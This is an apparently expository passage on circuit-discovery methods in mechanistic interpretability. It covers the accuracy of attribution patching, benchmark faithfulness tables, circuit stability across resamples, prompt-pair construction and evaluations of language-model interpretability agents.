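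Zhang and Wang measured errors in effect sizes and found that their five-step correction reduced the error of attribution patching by up to 82% on Llama 3.1 8B. They estimate that integrated gradients would take about 25 days per task on one graphics processor for a model of that size.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark instead tests how faithful the resulting circuits are. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) build circuits of many sizes from each method's scores, measure each circuit's faithfulness f, and compute the area between f and 1 over all sizes. An area of zero is best, since it means the circuit matches the full model at every size. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a public competition on the same benchmark, including the last two rows below.

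| Method (distance from the full model) | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG, interpolating inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, interpolating activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Average of three EAP variants and a learned mask | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
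| Edges with a consistent sign across resampled data | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

Exact patching did much worse than its approximations on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this may be because they ran it on fewer examples to save time. They also point out that the exact effect of removing one edge may not predict the effect of removing many. This second explanation applies equally to EAP, so it can't account for the gap by itself. The table doesn't show that the approximations measure single-edge effects better than exact patching, since exact patching defines those effects.

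The competition entries made modest gains on circuits that were already close to the full model, and they did not improve on every task. The entry in the last row scored 0.45 on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1 8B, where plain EAP scored 0.09. Approximations can also fail outright on a new task. In *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of how language models close parentheses, EAP did not produce reasonably faithful circuits in preliminary tests. The researchers instead used exact patching on attention heads and kept every MLP layer in the circuit to limit computation.

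### Why circuits vary between runs

A search can return different circuits for the same task even when the software works correctly. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, attribute part of this variation to differences in each edge's effect between prompts. They patched every edge of GPT-2 small exactly and found that the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was typically about half its mean. With edge attribution patching (EAP), the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Exact patching would therefore reduce the noise but not eliminate it.

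They then repeated the whole search on altered data, using GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. Overlap is again the number of shared edges divided by the total number of distinct edges.

| Change to the data | Average overlap between circuits |
|---|---|
| Resample the same prompts with replacement | 0.56 |
| Generate a new set of prompts | 0.79 |
| Paraphrase the prompts | 0.80 |

Changing the search settings could reduce the overlap much further. On Greater-Than in the instruction-tuned Llama model, the circuit from one setting had an overlap of 0.086 with the most typical circuit. But the first circuit had 10 edges and the typical one had 28, so their overlap could not have exceeded 10/28, or 0.36. On IOI, the circuits in this comparison had only 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. Their instability is a reason to be cautious about reporting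 such circuits, but it is weaker evidence about circuits that reproduce the behaviour well.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is at least 0.8 across 100 or more resamples. Researchers can at least report the average overlap, since gradient methods make the repeated searches practical.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, attribute some of the variation to how EAP-IG averages its gradients. EAP-IG gives each step the same weight, although an activation may change a lot in one step and hardly at all in the next. Their method, CEAP, weights each gradient by the change in that step:

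EAP-IG: (total change / Z) × Σₖ gradientₖ

CEAP: Σₖ gradientₖ × changeₖ

Suppose an activation goes from 0 to 9 and then to 10, and the output equals the activation, capped at 8. The gradient is 1 when the activation is 0, and 0 when it is 9. EAP-IG gives (10/2) × (1 + 0) = 5, while CEAP gives 1 × 9 + 0 × 1 = 9, which is closer to the true change of 8. Across four models and three tasks, the circuits CEAP found from separate samples generally overlapped with each other at least as much as those EAP-IG found, and the two methods' circuits were similarly faithful.

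Better averaging cannot remove variation that comes from the model. When Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each prompt, the circuits clustered by sentence template. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates formed two groups with almost no circuit overlap between them. This may be compatible with the overlap of 0.80 under paraphrasing, because Méloux and colleagues compared circuits averaged over whole datasets and did not paraphrase the agreement prompts. An average over several templates can be stable even if no single prompt uses the whole circuit. Searching each template separately before combining them is safer.

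### Writing prompt pairs

Even with faster computation, counterfactual resampling, path patching and interchange interventions need pairs of prompts that line up, usually token by token. Rai and colleagues kept each pair the same length so that EAP-IG would compare matching positions. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* used synthetic prompts with a fixed structure, changing facts or rules so that the model would choose a different token at the step under study.

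Zero and mean ablation need no pairs, so they are easier to apply to ordinary text.

*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes constructing prompt pairs as the practical bottleneck that has kept circuit discovery mostly to a few standard tasks. Its software, CircuitKIT, builds the second prompt in each pair from a template the user supplies for a dataset. This saves programming, but a person still has to decide what the template should change. Of CircuitKIT's 13 search algorithms, 11 need pairs. The other two are a learned mask that trains on clean prompts alone and a method that tracks each component's contribution through the forward pass.

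An open-ended answer rarely has a natural alternative of the same length to compare it with. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) replaces the model's response with padding tokens and uses the activations from this padded version instead. This tests which components the model needs to produce its response at all, which is a much broader question than why it chose one answer over another. The padded input may also be very different from what the model normally processes.

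*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) keeps prompts of different lengths and matches activations by their position in the response. Patching two selected groups of tokens recovered 16.2% of the difference between output distributions in a Gemma 4 model and 19.3% in a DeepSeek model. Patching the selected tokens recovered 2.3 to 8.1 times as much as patching the same number of random ones. Looser alignment can therefore detect an effect, but most of the difference remained unexplained.

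### Language models as experimenters

Language models can now write prompt pairs, propose hypotheses and choose experiments. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built such a system with Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025. The system received 20 task prompts and the components of a known circuit, and had to explain what each component does. In each round it proposed three to five hypotheses, then requested attention maps, activation patches or other measurements. It could also write new prompts, and a tool listed their tokens by position so that the system could patch the right ones. It averaged 14.2 tool calls per component.

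In one study, a model designed its own experiments to explain circuits from six published analyses. Its explanations were competitive with those of human experts but did not consistently match them. A simpler system that received a fixed set of measurements and answered in one pass did about as well, so letting the model design its own experiments brought no consistent benefit in this study.

The comparison with published work is also a doubtful measure of reliability. Claude seemed to have memorised at least one of the analyses, and it could guess others from superficial cues. The published explanations could be wrong too. Researchers had labelled one head in Pythia 160M a previous-token head, but in 150 ordinary texts it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time.

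The evaluation scored final explanations, so it doesn't measure how often the prompt pairs the model wrote were sound. A pair can look sensible and still change two features at once or shift every later token by one position. Software can check that both prompts have the same number of tokens and that the model under study gives the expected answer to each, but a person should still read a sample for unintended differences. Newer models may write better pairs, but confirming that would require the same checks.

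### When to confirm with exact patching

An approximation is enough for making a shortlist, comparing search settings or choosing which layers to study. It works best for small components and closely matched prompts. For whole layers or the residual stream, exact patching is better from the start, because there are fewer items to patch and the gradient is less reliable.

If a paper claims that a particular component matters, or reports the size of its effect, the researcher should patch that component exactly. This takes little compute when there are few components to check. Checking the top 100 edges of GPT-2 small on 500 pairs takes 50,000 runs, about 0.3% of the runs needed to check every edge. Zhang and Wang's reliability score can help researchers decide which other edges to check.

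Checking only the top-ranked components removes false positives but misses any important component ranked near the bottom by the gradient. To address this, Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of the remaining components and use the results to estimate an upper limit on any missed effect. The estimate assumes that effects roughly add, so backup components can make it too low. Claiming that a component is irrelevant therefore still requires exact patching and joint ablation.

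The finished circuit also needs an exact test, because the search mostly scores edges separately. A faithfulness score based on a single replacement value can misrank circuits. Ablating everything outside the circuit takes only one patched run per prompt, so there is little reason to skip this test or to use only one replacement value.
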